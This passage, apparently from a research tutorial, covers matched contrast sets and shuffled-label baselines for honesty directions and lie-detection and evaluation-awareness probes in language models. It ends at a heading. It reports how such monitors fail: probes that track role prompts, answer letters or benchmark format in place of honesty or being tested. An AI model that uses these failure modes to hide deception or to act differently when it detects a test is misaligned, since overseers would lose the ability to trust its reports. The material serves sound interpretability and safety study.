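Without the mirror images, the word "failing" would appear only in honest replies in both settings, which would raise the cosine. Adding them gives the honest and dishonest groups in each setting exactly the same notes and replies, paired differently. If an activation were just the sum of a part for the note and a part for the reply, the value direction would be zero. Any difference that remains after the subtraction therefore depends on how the reply relates to the note.

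One remaining confound is that only the honest replies repeat the last word of the note, so the direction may represent repetition instead of honesty. Paraphrasing the note helps. A more thorough fix is to give the model two documents that disagree, such as the mechanic's note and the seller's advertisement, and ask about each in half of the items. Both replies then repeat a word from the prompt, and the honest reply is the one that matches the document the question is about.

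In a badly matched pair for the coding task, the honest version might follow the system prompt "Always be honest" and say, "Unfortunately, 2 of the 14 tests are still failing: test_login and test_export. I couldn't find the cause." The dishonest version might follow "You are a con man" and say, "All done, everything passes!" The system prompts, the bad news and the exclamation mark raise the cosine if they also appear in the casual pairs. The function names and digits appear only in the coding pairs, so they lower it. The difference in length could raise or lower it. Because these errors can go in both directions, we can't correct the score afterwards by guessing their net effect.

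In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that the system prompt alone can greatly change a lie-detection probe's score. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, with true answers given as a helpful assistant and false ones given in a role, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then put the true answers behind the same role prompts as the false ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on the same factual statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt went from 0.906 to 0.901.

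### Differences that aren't in the text

The second probe had the better-matched training data, but it failed another of von Klinski and colleagues' tests. They gave the model simple sums and told it to answer in square brackets, then used the probe to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. The probe scored 0.032, meaning it nearly always ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5, and the exception tended to rank answers backwards in general.

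Von Klinski and colleagues' proposed explanation is that honest replies in ordinary training data also comply with what the model has learned to do and are more probable under the model. Compliance and probability depend on the model as well as the reply, so a researcher can't see them by comparing two texts. When two settings are compared, the differences in compliance and probability would usually have the same sign in both, which raises the cosine.

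To address this, von Klinski and colleagues add questions for which the system prompt demands the false answer. Both answers come after the same prompt, and the label still depends only on the facts, so the true answer now violates the prompt and is improbable. The demanded answer received more than 99% of the probability shared between the two. A probe trained on plain statements, negated statements and these questions scored 0.976 when both answers came after the same role prompt, and 1.000 on the tests for compliance and probability. The perfect scores mostly confirm that the training data worked as intended. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no roles of that kind. Even so, their list of hidden features is unlikely to be complete. In Gemma 4 31B, an older probe scored nearly perfectly on all their confounder tests but only 0.171 when both answers came after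 the same role prompt.

The model might never produce replies that were written for it, so some researchers prefer to sample its own replies and sort them into honest and dishonest. But then they no longer control what else differs between the two groups. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for a task with the labels "entailment" and "contradiction". If the model's failures cluster in one class, the difference between successes and failures mostly captures the label. The same would happen with honesty if an agent lied mainly when tests failed, because the honest group would then contain mostly replies about passing tests. The paper suggests balancing the two groups by class. For the agent, that means keeping equal numbers of honest and dishonest replies about failing tests, and likewise about passing ones.

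### Matching within a setting and across settings

The pairs above match texts within a setting, so that the value is present in one text and absent from the other. A researcher can also match across settings by using the same items in both, for example by putting the mechanic's note in a chat and in a file that a coding agent reads. The shared content then raises the similarity score.

Each pair's difference contains the value plus something peculiar to the item, such as how the model represents a false claim about a gearbox in particular. Averaging over items shrinks the peculiar part without eliminating it. As before, let S be the squared length of the true value direction and N the squared length of the error, which here consists of the leftover peculiar parts. Then

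```
cosine ≈ (ρ·S + κ·N) / (S + N)
```

where ρ is the true cosine between the two value directions and κ is the cosine between the leftovers in the two settings. With different items in each setting, κ is close to 0. With the same items, it could approach 1. When N equals S, two unrelated values then score 0.5 instead of 0, and an identical value scores 1 instead of 0.5. Since N shrinks as items are added, the problem is much worse with 16 pairs than with 1,000.

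Matching items across settings can help separate a change of setting from a change of topic. If the casual items all concern cars and the coding items all concern logins, a low cosine may only reflect the different topics. A good compromise is to draw all items from one pool, assign half to each setting at random, and then swap the halves. This gives two directions per setting. The researcher can then compare the cross-setting cosines for the same items with those for different items, and the difference estimates the contribution of shared content. Where the items have to be the same in both settings, the null baseline needs a joint shuffle, which preserves the shared content.

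### Crossing format with the value

If every honest text is a list and every dishonest text is prose, matching the wording won't separate honesty from format. In a crossed design, each format contains equal numbers of honest and dishonest texts, and each setting contains every format. A researcher can then compute the value direction separately for lists, prose and multiple choice, and check whether the cosine similarity between settings depends on the format. It may well do so. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven prompt types in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. All seven produced directions that steered the model the right way on average, but the directions often differed from one another when compared by cosine similarity.

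Research on evaluation awareness gives the clearest example of what happens without crossing. Earlier studies trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chats, and took their accuracy as evidence that models represent being tested. Format could also explain that accuracy, because benchmark questions come in rigid templates, often with lettered options, and chats don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) crossed format with whether the text came from a benchmark or a chat. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard test collections, and the chats from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. To get benchmark text in chat format, Devbunova took opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue. To get chats in benchmark format, Devbunova had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT messages as benchmark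 questions, leaving out messages that fitted no template.

The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned from 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 chats of matched length, and the paired probe learned from all four cells. At layer 24, they classified the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

| Prompts | Format | Intended class | Standard probe | Paired probe |
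|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | benchmark | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | casual | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | casual | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages, rewritten | benchmark | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified 94.5% of the reformatted user messages as tests, and the figure was almost the same at the other layers. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone without a template had practically no effect, so the template, rather than the tone, caused these classifications.

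A user's question rewritten with four lettered options is arguably a test question, so the probe may have been right. The "deployment" label is based on where the message came from, and the rewrite may have changed what kind of message it is. This limits what the 94.5% figure can show about evaluation awareness. The standard probe is still flawed, because it also missed every MuTual line.

### Did the paired probe learn the datasets?

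Devbunova concludes that paired training lets the probe learn the context itself, but the probe could instead be detecting ShareGPT content in either format. All the deployment items come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation items do, so such a probe would produce much the same figures.

The MuTual result makes this explanation hard to dismiss. The paired probe classified all of the opening lines of dialogue as evaluation, although a line separated from its test item contains little that would mark it as a test. These lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the original chats. DeepSeek-V3 produced all of the rewritten messages and may have left a recognisable style on one class of benchmark-format prompts.

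The split between training and test data could make this problem worse. Devbunova describes a standard 80/20 split and doesn't mention keeping each ShareGPT message and its rewrite on the same side. If a pair was split up, the probe could have been trained on the content of a test item.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. This is weaker evidence, since those prompts read like requests from ordinary users and even a probe that did track context might misclassify them. Still, the paired probe's success hasn't carried over to evaluation items from a new source. None of this changes the finding about the standard probe, because a probe that detected ShareGPT text would have put the rewritten messages in the deployment class.

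A researcher could settle the question by training the probe on some benchmarks and one collection of chats, then testing it on a different benchmark and a different collection, each in both formats. A cleaner option is to draw both classes from the same source, as Noël (2026) does in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* by wrapping identical task text in different framings.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used matched prompts to compute a direction but tested it on unmatched data. They computed the direction from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used it to separate chats in WildChat, a collection of user conversations, from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. In each of six models, the direction scored above 0.7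 at the best layer, although it fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. They used neither dataset to compute the direction, so it can't have been fitted to them. But chats and benchmark questions also differ in format, and a direction that responded to format would separate them too.

The equivalent precaution for honesty is to take equal numbers of honest and dishonest texts from every source, then check that the direction still separates them in a source that wasn't used to compute it.

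### Answer letters and order

Multiple-choice items are convenient because the model's answer is a single token, but the activation also encodes which token it is. The usual control is to counterbalance the letters, making A the honest option in half of the items and B in the other half. The letter's contribution then has opposite signs in the two halves and cancels in the average.

Balancing the A/B assignment exactly is better than flipping a coin for each item. With 100 pairs, random assignment typically leaves an imbalance of about 10%, so about a tenth of the difference between A and B remains in the contrast. If that difference is five times as long as the value's contribution, the remainder is half as long as that contribution. Reusing the same assignment in both settings would then give two unrelated values a cosine of 0.2. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) avoids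 the problem by presenting each question in both orders and averaging the two contrasts.

Skipping this step can have severe consequences. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that people consider taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Their pairs are tightly matched. In one pair, cooking food on a boat is taboo when the person is an engineer and expected when the person is a chef. They extracted a direction with the answer key A = taboo, B = normal, C = expected, then steered four models with it while changing only the key. Steering should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if the direction represents that meaning, but should still favour C if it represents the third option's identifier.

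With the original key, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. Under the five other keys, it still shifted the log-probability gap between the letters from the original key by 3.00 to 4.13 in the same direction. The effect on the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, and under two of the keys, steering towards a judgment made it less likely.

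Gao and colleagues then crossed the six keys with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six display orders, which gave 108 conditions. The effect tracked the option's index, so a direction extracted with C as the target also favoured Z or 3, though less strongly. It tracked the index more than the row on the screen in all four models, and more than the meaning in all but Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect was 2.20 for meaning and 1.55 for index. The results also varied by dataset. Index had the larger effect overall on judgments of logical inference, again except in Qwen, but meaning had the larger effect under every new key on judgments about good and bad actions. The problem doesn't arise in every model and task, so researchers have to test for it in their own.

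Their data also allow a rough estimate of what the key does to a cosine. When Gao and colleagues averaged the directions extracted under all six keys, the average was only 0.747 times as long as the individual directions. If the six directions have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is

```
(6 × 0.747² − 1) / 5 ≈ 0.47
```

All six come from the same training pairs in the same setting. Two researchers whose methods differed only in the answer key could therefore report a cosine of about 0.5 for the same contrast. If both settings share a key, the cosine could instead be high merely because both directions encode the same letters.

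The averaged direction also worked better for steering. In Llama and Gemma, its effect now tracked the meaning more than the index, and in Mistral the index kept only a small lead. Another remedy is to take the activation before the model reads the answer options. This cut the effect on the old letters by 98.3%, but it also cut the already tiny effect on the intended meaning by more than half. The earlier position therefore removes the influence of the letters but may not capture the judgment.

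Counterbalancing answer options does not always remove their effect on steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the answer letters across 40 datasets, along with the words "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. Steering still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word, and the preferred letter varied between datasets. They suspect that the directions encode spurious features. However, a balanced average contains little of the letter itself, so the bias may instead lie in how the model responds to steering. To check whether a comparison between settings depends on the letter, one can compute one direction from the items where A is the honest answer and another from those where B is, then report the cosine of each with its counterpart from the other setting.

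### Length

Devbunova's two main datasets initially differed in length, with a median of 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for chats. Devbunova corrected this with histogram matching, dividing the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drawing as many chats for each bin as it had questions.

This makes the distributions agree, but it also selects unusually long chats, which may differ from ordinary ones in content. For written pairs, it's better to match length within each pair and to count tokens instead of characters, since the model processes tokens. If an honest reply needs an extra clause to explain a problem, the dishonest reply can have a neutral clause of the same length. Unmatched lengths can also distort the cosine through the huge first-token activations described earlier.

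### Leaks in machine rewrites

Researchers often use a language model to turn honest texts into dishonest ones, or prose into lists, and the model may add unrequested content. Some of Devbunova's rewritten questions included an "Answer:" field that was already filled in. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before this was cleaned up and 94–95% afterwards. For rewrites that also used a formal tone, the share rose from 51–68% to 88–91%. The leaked answers had masked most of the format effect, so a leak can make a confound look smaller than it is.

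In an honesty set, likely leaks include a hedge in every dishonest version ("it seems that the tests pass"), a cheerful opening, or a remark that reveals the lie. Searching for phrases that occur in only one group finds the obvious leaks, and reading a random sample finds others. Having the same model rewrite both members of a pair also helps, because its style cancels when one representation is subtracted from the other.

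### Classifiers that see only the surface

A final check on the wording is to train three simple classifiers to tell honest from dishonest texts, one using only length, one only word counts, and one only punctuation and capital letters. If any of them does clearly better than chance, the groups still differ in surface features. Noël found that surface form alone largely separates the items used to score several published evaluation-awareness probes.

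In the mirrored design above, each word occurs equally often in honest and dishonest texts, so a word-count classifier cannot tell them apart. But if the researcher holds out a single text, its words become slightly less common in the remaining texts with the same label, and the classifier will tend to mislabel it. The score then falls below chance only because of how the data was split. The researcher can avoid this by holding out a note, its mirror image and all four replies together.

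A score of 0.5 rules out only differences in the features the classifier uses. A word-count classifier can't detect that honest replies repeat a word from the prompt, so checking for that requires a separate classifier that measures the overlap between prompt and reply. When a classifier can tell the two sets apart, the words it weights most heavily usually show which texts need rewriting.

Rewriting can't always remove a surface difference. In those cases it helps to add control pairs, which have the same surface difference but don't differ in the value being studied. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) includes 23 pairs of prompts built around types of deception, seven of which are about non-deceptive behaviour, and 34 more that vary how the prompt expresses the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. If a direction computed from control pairs closely resembles the honesty direction,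 the honesty direction probably mostly reflects surface features.

### Pairs that are too close

Matching can also remove the value being studied. Suppose a researcher deletes the mechanic's note so that all the casual items have identical prompts. The replies still state that the gearbox is failing or working, but without the note neither is honest or dishonest. Softening a lie has the same effect, because "The gearbox has some wear" and "The gearbox has some life left" can both be true of the same car.

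Gao and colleagues found four pairs of identical texts with different labels among 1,536 NormBank test pairs.

Over-matching usually lowers the cosine because S shrinks while N stays the same. If N is 1, reducing S from 4 to 0.25 lowers the expected cosine for an identical value from 0.8 to 0.2, making it look like two separate values. If a surface feature with a squared length of 1 survives in both settings, the cosine falls only to 0.56, but most of that similarity comes from the surface feature.

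Wording is a large part of some values, such as kindness. A kind reply and a cold one will differ in vocabulary, and pairs that a classifier using word counts can't distinguish may no longer differ in kindness. Honesty allows much stricter matching because it depends on the relation between a statement and the facts.

Human raters can detect over-matching by reading the prompt and both replies, unlabeled and in random order, and choosing the more honest reply. If they can't do better than chance, the replies are too similar. They should also check that the replies don't differ in topic, tone or difficulty. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) plans a similar audit for prompts that differ in framing. Three annotators see the task with the framing masked, and a pair stays only if at least two judge the versions equivalent in intent and expected answers. A second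 pass checks that the versions differ only in the designated slots. That audit guards against pairs that differ too much, so a study of values would have to add the question about honesty.

The model may also fail to detect a difference that is plain to people. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the model as a helpful assistant, and discarded questions where its answers didn't agree with the truth. A false reply in their data therefore contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the unsteered models classified only about half of the NormBank texts correctly (guessing gives a third), so they probably missed the difference in many pairs. Steering still followed the index more than the meaning when Gao and colleagues kept only the 309 pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six answer keys, so over-matching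 doesn't explain that result.

Filtering items by the model's behaviour can unbalance a comparison between settings. If the model recognises more of the lies in casual advice than in coding, the casual set will keep harder items that were dropped from the coding set. Removing an item from both settings if it fails the filter in either one keeps the same items in both.

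## Shuffled-label baselines for the similarity of two directions

Suppose the honesty directions from casual advice and from coding have a cosine of 0.25, in a model with 3,584 numbers per activation. Two directions chosen uniformly at random in a space that large would almost never have a cosine that high. But directions computed from the same texts might, even if the labels were meaningless. Repeatedly shuffling the labels and recomputing the directions shows how often this happens.

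The idea of shuffling labels comes from research on probes. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which a researcher also trains a probe on random labels and reports how much better it does on the real ones. They wanted to catch probes flexible enough to learn even random labels. Noël adapts the control to difference-of-means directions and points out that a difference of means isn't flexible in that way, so here random labels show what the method for computing the direction produces when the labels carry no information.

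### The procedure

1. Run every text through the model once and save the activations. They stay fixed from here on.
2. Compute the two real directions and their cosine.
3. In each setting, reassign the labels "honest" and "dishonest" at random, keeping the group sizes.
4. Recompute both directions and their cosine, with the same layers, pooling and centring as before.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then compute

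```
p = (1 + number of null cosines at least as high as the real one) / (draws + 1)
```

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so p can't be zero. With 999 draws, the smallest possible value is 0.001. With too few draws, p can't fall below the significance threshold, whatever the data. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) began with 100 draws for each of three null baselines. After correction for the three tests, the smallest possible p was 0.03, above the threshold of 0.01.

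In one shuffle of the toy data, swapping the labels of (10, 5, 4) and (10, 1, 1) in casual advice changes the direction from (2, 2, 1) to (2, −2, −2). Swapping the labels of (13, 3, 2) and (12, 1, 2) in the coding task changes the direction from (1, 2, −2) to (0, 0, −2). These two meaningless directions have a cosine of 0.58, higher than the cosine of 0.44 between the real directions.

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, ran this procedure on word vectors. They fitted a direction for an emotional quality, such as how pleasant a word is, separately in Polish, English and French, then shuffled the ratings within each language 1,000 times. Every comparison gave p < 0.001, even though the cosine between the English and Polish directions had a 95% interval of 0.87–0.89 for pleasantness and 0.64–0.72 for dominance.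 The p-value therefore indicates that the similarity isn't an accident of meaningless labels, but it doesn't measure how large the similarity is.

Sikora and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which checks whether two directions differ. They pooled the words of two languages, shuffled the language labels, and refitted the directions. The two random halves give nearly the same direction, so the null cosines are close to 1 and a real difference gives a cosine below them. They warn that a low p can also arise because the two word lists differ in content, which would be a constant concern when comparing casual chat with code.

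Recomputing the directions in step 4 matters because the real labels have already shaped the real directions. For example, *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. Permuting the labels along the finished axis gave strong evidence for the order of the roles, but rebuilding the axis in each of 20,000 draws gave weaker evidence. That paper uses absolute cosines. A study of honesty should keep the sign, since both directions run from dishonest to honest and a cosine of −0.5 would itself be a finding.

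If a paper reports the cosine at the best layer, each shuffled draw must also use its own best layer. The researcher applies one set of shuffled labels to all the layers, computes the cosine at each, and keeps the maximum. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) takes the maximum over features in the same way. The largest difference between groups was 31.55 with the real labels, while the largest in each shuffled draw averaged 1.43 over 200 draws. The paper uses the raw difference because dividing by the standard deviation made random labels look better than real ones. Cosine divides by the lengths of the two directions, which shuffling also changes, and this causes a problem discussed below.

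### Flipping signs in matched pairs

With matched pairs, the researcher shuffles labels within each pair instead of across the whole set. Swapping a pair's honest and dishonest labels flips the sign of its difference, so each draw gives every pair difference a random plus or minus sign and averages the results.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a difference of means is the same however the items are paired. The null distribution, however, depends on whether the shuffle keeps the pairs balanced between groups. An unrestricted shuffle can put most of the gearbox texts in one group and most of the brake texts in the other, which adds a topic difference to the null directions that the pairing kept out of the real ones. Sign flips, which randomly swap the labels within pairs, avoid this because each group still has one member of every pair.

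A sign-flip test is exact if swapping the members of a pair wouldn't change the distribution of the data. This means that it gives p ≤ 0.05 at most 5% of the time when the labels mean nothing. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) traces the test to Fisher in 1935 and derives its limit for small samples. Reversing all the signs gives the same two-sided result, so with n pairs p can't fall below 2/2ⁿ. The same minimum applies to a cosine when both settings receive the same flips, because reversing both directions leaves their cosine unchanged. The smallest possible p is 0.0625 with five pairs and 0.031 with six.

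### How widely chance cosines spread

The spread of the null follows from a short derivation. Write dᵢ for the difference of pair i in setting A and Σ_A for the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ over the pairs, a matrix that records how strongly the differences extend in each direction. Σ_B is its counterpart in the other setting. If each setting has n pairs and its own random signs, the null directions u and w average zero and have covariances Σ_A/n and Σ_B/n. With tr for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries,

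```
average of (u · w)²            = tr(Σ_A Σ_B) / n²
average |u|² × average |w|²    = tr(Σ_A) · tr(Σ_B) / n²

variance of cos(u, w)          ≈ tr(Σ_A Σ_B) / (tr(Σ_A) · tr(Σ_B))
```

The last line treats the lengths as nearly constant, and it somewhat overstates the spread when one direction dominates. If the two matrices are equal, with eigenvalues λ (the amount of variation along each principal component), it becomes

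```
variance of cos(u, w) ≈ Σλ² / (Σλ)² = 1 / D
```

where D is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. D equals the full number of coordinates if the differences vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they all lie along one line. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, sets up the same model of random directions with unequal variances and arrives at the same effective dimension.

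For the cosine of 0.25, the choice of D decides the matter:

| Assumption | D | Standard deviation of chance cosines | 0.25 is this many standard deviations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 3,584 directions vary equally | 3,584 | 0.017 | 15 |
| effective dimension of 40 | 40 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

At 1.6 standard deviations the one-sided p-value is about 0.06.

An effective dimension of 40 is realistic. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured one component of the residual stream in a range of models and found values from 33 to 65. The values did not increase with width. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, both with 8,192 coordinates, had 36.0 and 42.5, while the narrowest models were at the top of the range. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, reports 19 for the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B and 1.02 for its middle layer. Those values would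 give standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.99, the second of which means that nearly every pair of random directions is parallel or opposite. But Quemy measured activations on ordinary text, where a few huge entries can hold most of the variance. Taking the difference within each pair cancels some of that variance, so a researcher needs to calculate D from the differences.

Estimates of D from small samples are too low. *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes that a covariance matrix estimated from N items has a rank of at most N − 1, which also caps the effective dimension, so 20 items can't give a value above 19. The formula with two matrices avoids this bias when the settings use different items, because the errors in Σ_A and Σ_B are unrelated. It also applies when the two settings vary along different directions, where chance cosines spread less than either setting's effective dimension implies.

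Adding items doesn't narrow the null distribution, because the n² in the numerator and denominator cancel. Luo and colleagues derive the same cancellation for the cosine between a sign-flipped direction and the real one. Shuffled directions get shorter as items are added, but cosine doesn't depend on length. Adding items does reduce the noise in the two real directions, which moves the real score towards its true value. If that value is 0.25 and D is 40, the score will settle at 1.6 standard deviations of the null, however many texts the researcher collects.

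### Random directions as a shortcut

Many papers skip the shuffling and compare the cosine with those between random directions spread evenly over the whole space. The arithmetic is simple, and the distribution of these random cosines is known exactly. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives this distribution and uses three standard deviations as a threshold, which is 0.108 for 768-dimensional vectors.

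*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why random directions can be too weak a baseline. Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace for a reckless persona in each of four domains, such as code and sports. These subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, but subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped even more (0.801, compared with 0.513 for the persona). In a separate comparison between fine-tuned models, an empirical null gave a cosine of 0.11, about eight times the 0.014 expected from random directions in that model's 5,120 dimensions. The observed cosine of 0.90 is far above both, but a cosine of 0.1 would have exceeded only the random-direction baseline.

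*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles labels to test whether a model represents a distinction. To test whether the distinction has parallel directions across conditions, it instead reorders the coordinates at random, separately in each condition. This keeps the values in each coordinate's column together but destroys any alignment between conditions. For a single pair of directions, this baseline is no stricter than the isotropic one. Randomly reordering one vector's entries gives their correlation with the other vector's entries a variance of exactly 1/(d − 1), where d is the number of coordinates, regardless of the effective dimension. In 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is again 0.017.

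A better shortcut is to draw random directions from the estimated covariance of the pair differences, which builds the effective dimension into the null but still doesn't account for the fitting procedure. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains the difference for interventions on a model: a covariance-matched direction tests whether any typical direction would produce the effect, while shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure would produce it without the information in the labels. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) instead whitens the vectors before computing any cosine. Successful whitening brings D close to d, so the simple baseline becomes appropriate, but whitening has the drawbacks described earlier.

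### When the shuffled directions copy the real one

A sign-flip test can miss the similarity of even two identical directions when the pair differences within each setting are nearly the same. Suppose every difference in a setting equals the same vector v. Averaging the differences after random sign flips gives v multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, and because cosine doesn't depend on length, the null direction is effectively v or −v. If this is true of both settings and they receive separate flips, about half of the null cosines equal the real cosine and half equal its negative, so p is about 0.5. If they receive the same flips, every null cosine equals the real one and p is 1.

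Casual advice is such a case in the toy data. With its items paired in the order listed, both differences are (2, 2, 1). Flipping one sign makes them cancel to a zero vector, for which cosine is undefined, and flipping neither or both gives a vector along the original line.

With actual contrast sets, null directions made by flipping signs can be close to the real direction. Luo and colleagues flipped the signs of 128 pair differences for resistance to flattery in Qwen3-14B. The resulting directions' cosines with the real direction had a standard deviation of 0.577, compared with 0.014 for isotropic random directions, whose cosines varied around zero. Of the 320 sign-flipped directions, 25.3% had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real direction. Four did better than the real direction when used for steering, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it.

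They give a way to predict the problem from the saved activations. With û for the real direction scaled to length 1,

```
A = root mean square of (dᵢ · û) / root mean square of |dᵢ|
```

A is the typical share of a pair difference that lies along the real direction, and it approximates the standard deviation of the cosine between null and real directions. It was 0.606 in this case and ranged from 0.424 to 0.983 over 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. These figures are for directions within one setting, but they imply that a null cosine between two settings contains the real cosine multiplied by both settings' values of A, with a random sign.

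A depends heavily on how the researcher writes the pairs, and the careful matching that improves a contrast set makes this test worse. In Noël's prompts, which put fixed framings around identical task text, the direction from a single pair has a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. In another published set, whose items vary in wording, that cosine is only 0.138. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses text pairs that follow a fixed template and differ only in the last word, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", so they probably belong near the top of this range.

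The simplest remedy is to require equal numbers of plus and minus signs in every draw. The part common to all the pairs then cancels exactly, and the null directions contain only what varies from item to item. Luo and colleagues used balanced flips in later experiments, with eight of each sign in every block of 16 pairs. However, the real labelling, which is all plus signs, is not a balanced pattern, so the test is no longer guaranteed to be exact. Subtracting the average difference from every pair's difference before flipping also removes the common part from the null directions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) tested this kind of centring in simulations of a related problem, where one set of flips applies to both human and automatic scores. When the automatic scores had a non-zero mean, the test was too conservative without centring, but its error rate stayed near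 5% with it.

Another remedy is to use the unnormalised dot product u · w instead of the cosine. If the value is consistent across pairs, shuffled directions are much shorter than the real one, and the dot product reflects this difference in length.

A third option is to keep the casual direction fixed, project the difference within each coding pair onto it, and flip the signs of those projections. The statistic is their mean. Nadaf runs sign-flip tests with a similar unnormalised mean, but for a different comparison.

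The table compares the options by calculation, not by experiment. It assumes 100 pairs per setting, different items in each setting, a true cosine of 0.5 between the two value directions, and item-to-item variation spread evenly over 40 directions that include those two. The two middle columns show how many null standard deviations separate the real score from the null average when the value makes up 10% or 90% of the squared length of a typical pair difference. The last column shows the probability of getting p < 0.05 when both settings have a real honesty direction but the two directions are unrelated.

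| Statistic | Value is 10% | Value is 90% | Unrelated values that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine, free sign flips | 2.8 | 1.1 | almost none |
| cosine, balanced sign flips | 2.9 | 3.2 | almost none |
| dot product, free sign flips | 30 | 99 | 35–43% |
| projections onto the casual direction | 7.1 | 9.9 | about 12% |

The last column shows that the dot product can't serve as evidence of a shared value, even though it looks by far the most powerful. Two unrelated directions, each estimated with a little noise, have a dot product slightly above or below zero. That error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the spread of the shuffled dot products shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so as n grows the error soon becomes very large relative to the null distribution. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the labels mean nothing, but we usually know already that this hypothesis is false, since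 a researcher would be unlikely to compare two honesty directions that couldn't separate honest from dishonest texts.

The projection test comes much closer to testing the relationship itself, but it still passes too many unrelated values because it ignores error in the casual direction. The cosine test with balanced flips is too strict. It compares the real score with scores from directions made purely of item-to-item variation, so a small but real similarity will never pass, as with the cosine of 0.25 above. I would trust a claim most if it passed both tests and the cosine was reported alongside A. Neither test can show whether two different values in the same model would score as high as honesty does when compared with itself across contexts.

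### When both settings use the same items

If the same mechanic's notes and test logs appear in both settings, the two directions share content unrelated to honesty. An independent shuffle draws new labels for each setting, so the difference for a given note may be added in the chat and subtracted in the coding task. This removes the similarity that comes from shared content. A joint shuffle preserves that similarity because it gives each item the same sign in both settings.

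Write eᵢ for the difference of item i in the second setting. Under joint flips the null cosines centre on approximately

```
Σ dᵢ · eᵢ / √( Σ|dᵢ|² · Σ|eᵢ|² )
```

which follows from the same reasoning as the spread, since each sign multiplies itself and becomes 1. If half the variance of the pair differences is shared between settings, the null centres near 0.5. With an effective dimension of 40, a real cosine of 0.55 is 3.5 standard deviations above an independent null, and only 0.4 above a joint one.

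There seems to be no published joint shuffle of two value directions, but the method has been used for other statistics. *One pool, many targets* (2026) compares two correlations and applies each permutation to both models. The two null distributions weren't centred on zero or on the same value. In one condition, their centres differed by −0.0242 and the raw gap between the correlations was −0.0216, so subtracting each null's centre from its correlation changed the gap from negative to positive.

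A joint null can also overcorrect. Averaging over many items removes most of the shared content from the real directions, but a shuffled direction consists mostly of that content, and cosine similarity ignores how short the direction is. With 100 items, suppose the value makes up 10% of the squared length of each difference and half of the rest is shared. If the true cosine between the values is 0.4, the real score will be about 0.41 and the joint null will centre on 0.49, so a genuine similarity will score below the null. Balanced flips don't help, because they remove the value from the null and leave the content in.

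Here the dot product is useful as a correction, though not as a test. Shared content adds the same expected amount to the real dot product as to the shuffled ones. If the value's squared length is 1, that amount is 0.045 in this example, the real dot product is 0.445, and the joint shuffles average 0.049. Subtracting the shuffled average before dividing by the lengths gives (0.445 − 0.049) / 1.09 ≈ 0.36. For unrelated values, the same calculation gives zero. Using different items in the two settings avoids the problem, and an independent shuffle is then the right one.

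### Shuffling within topic or length groups

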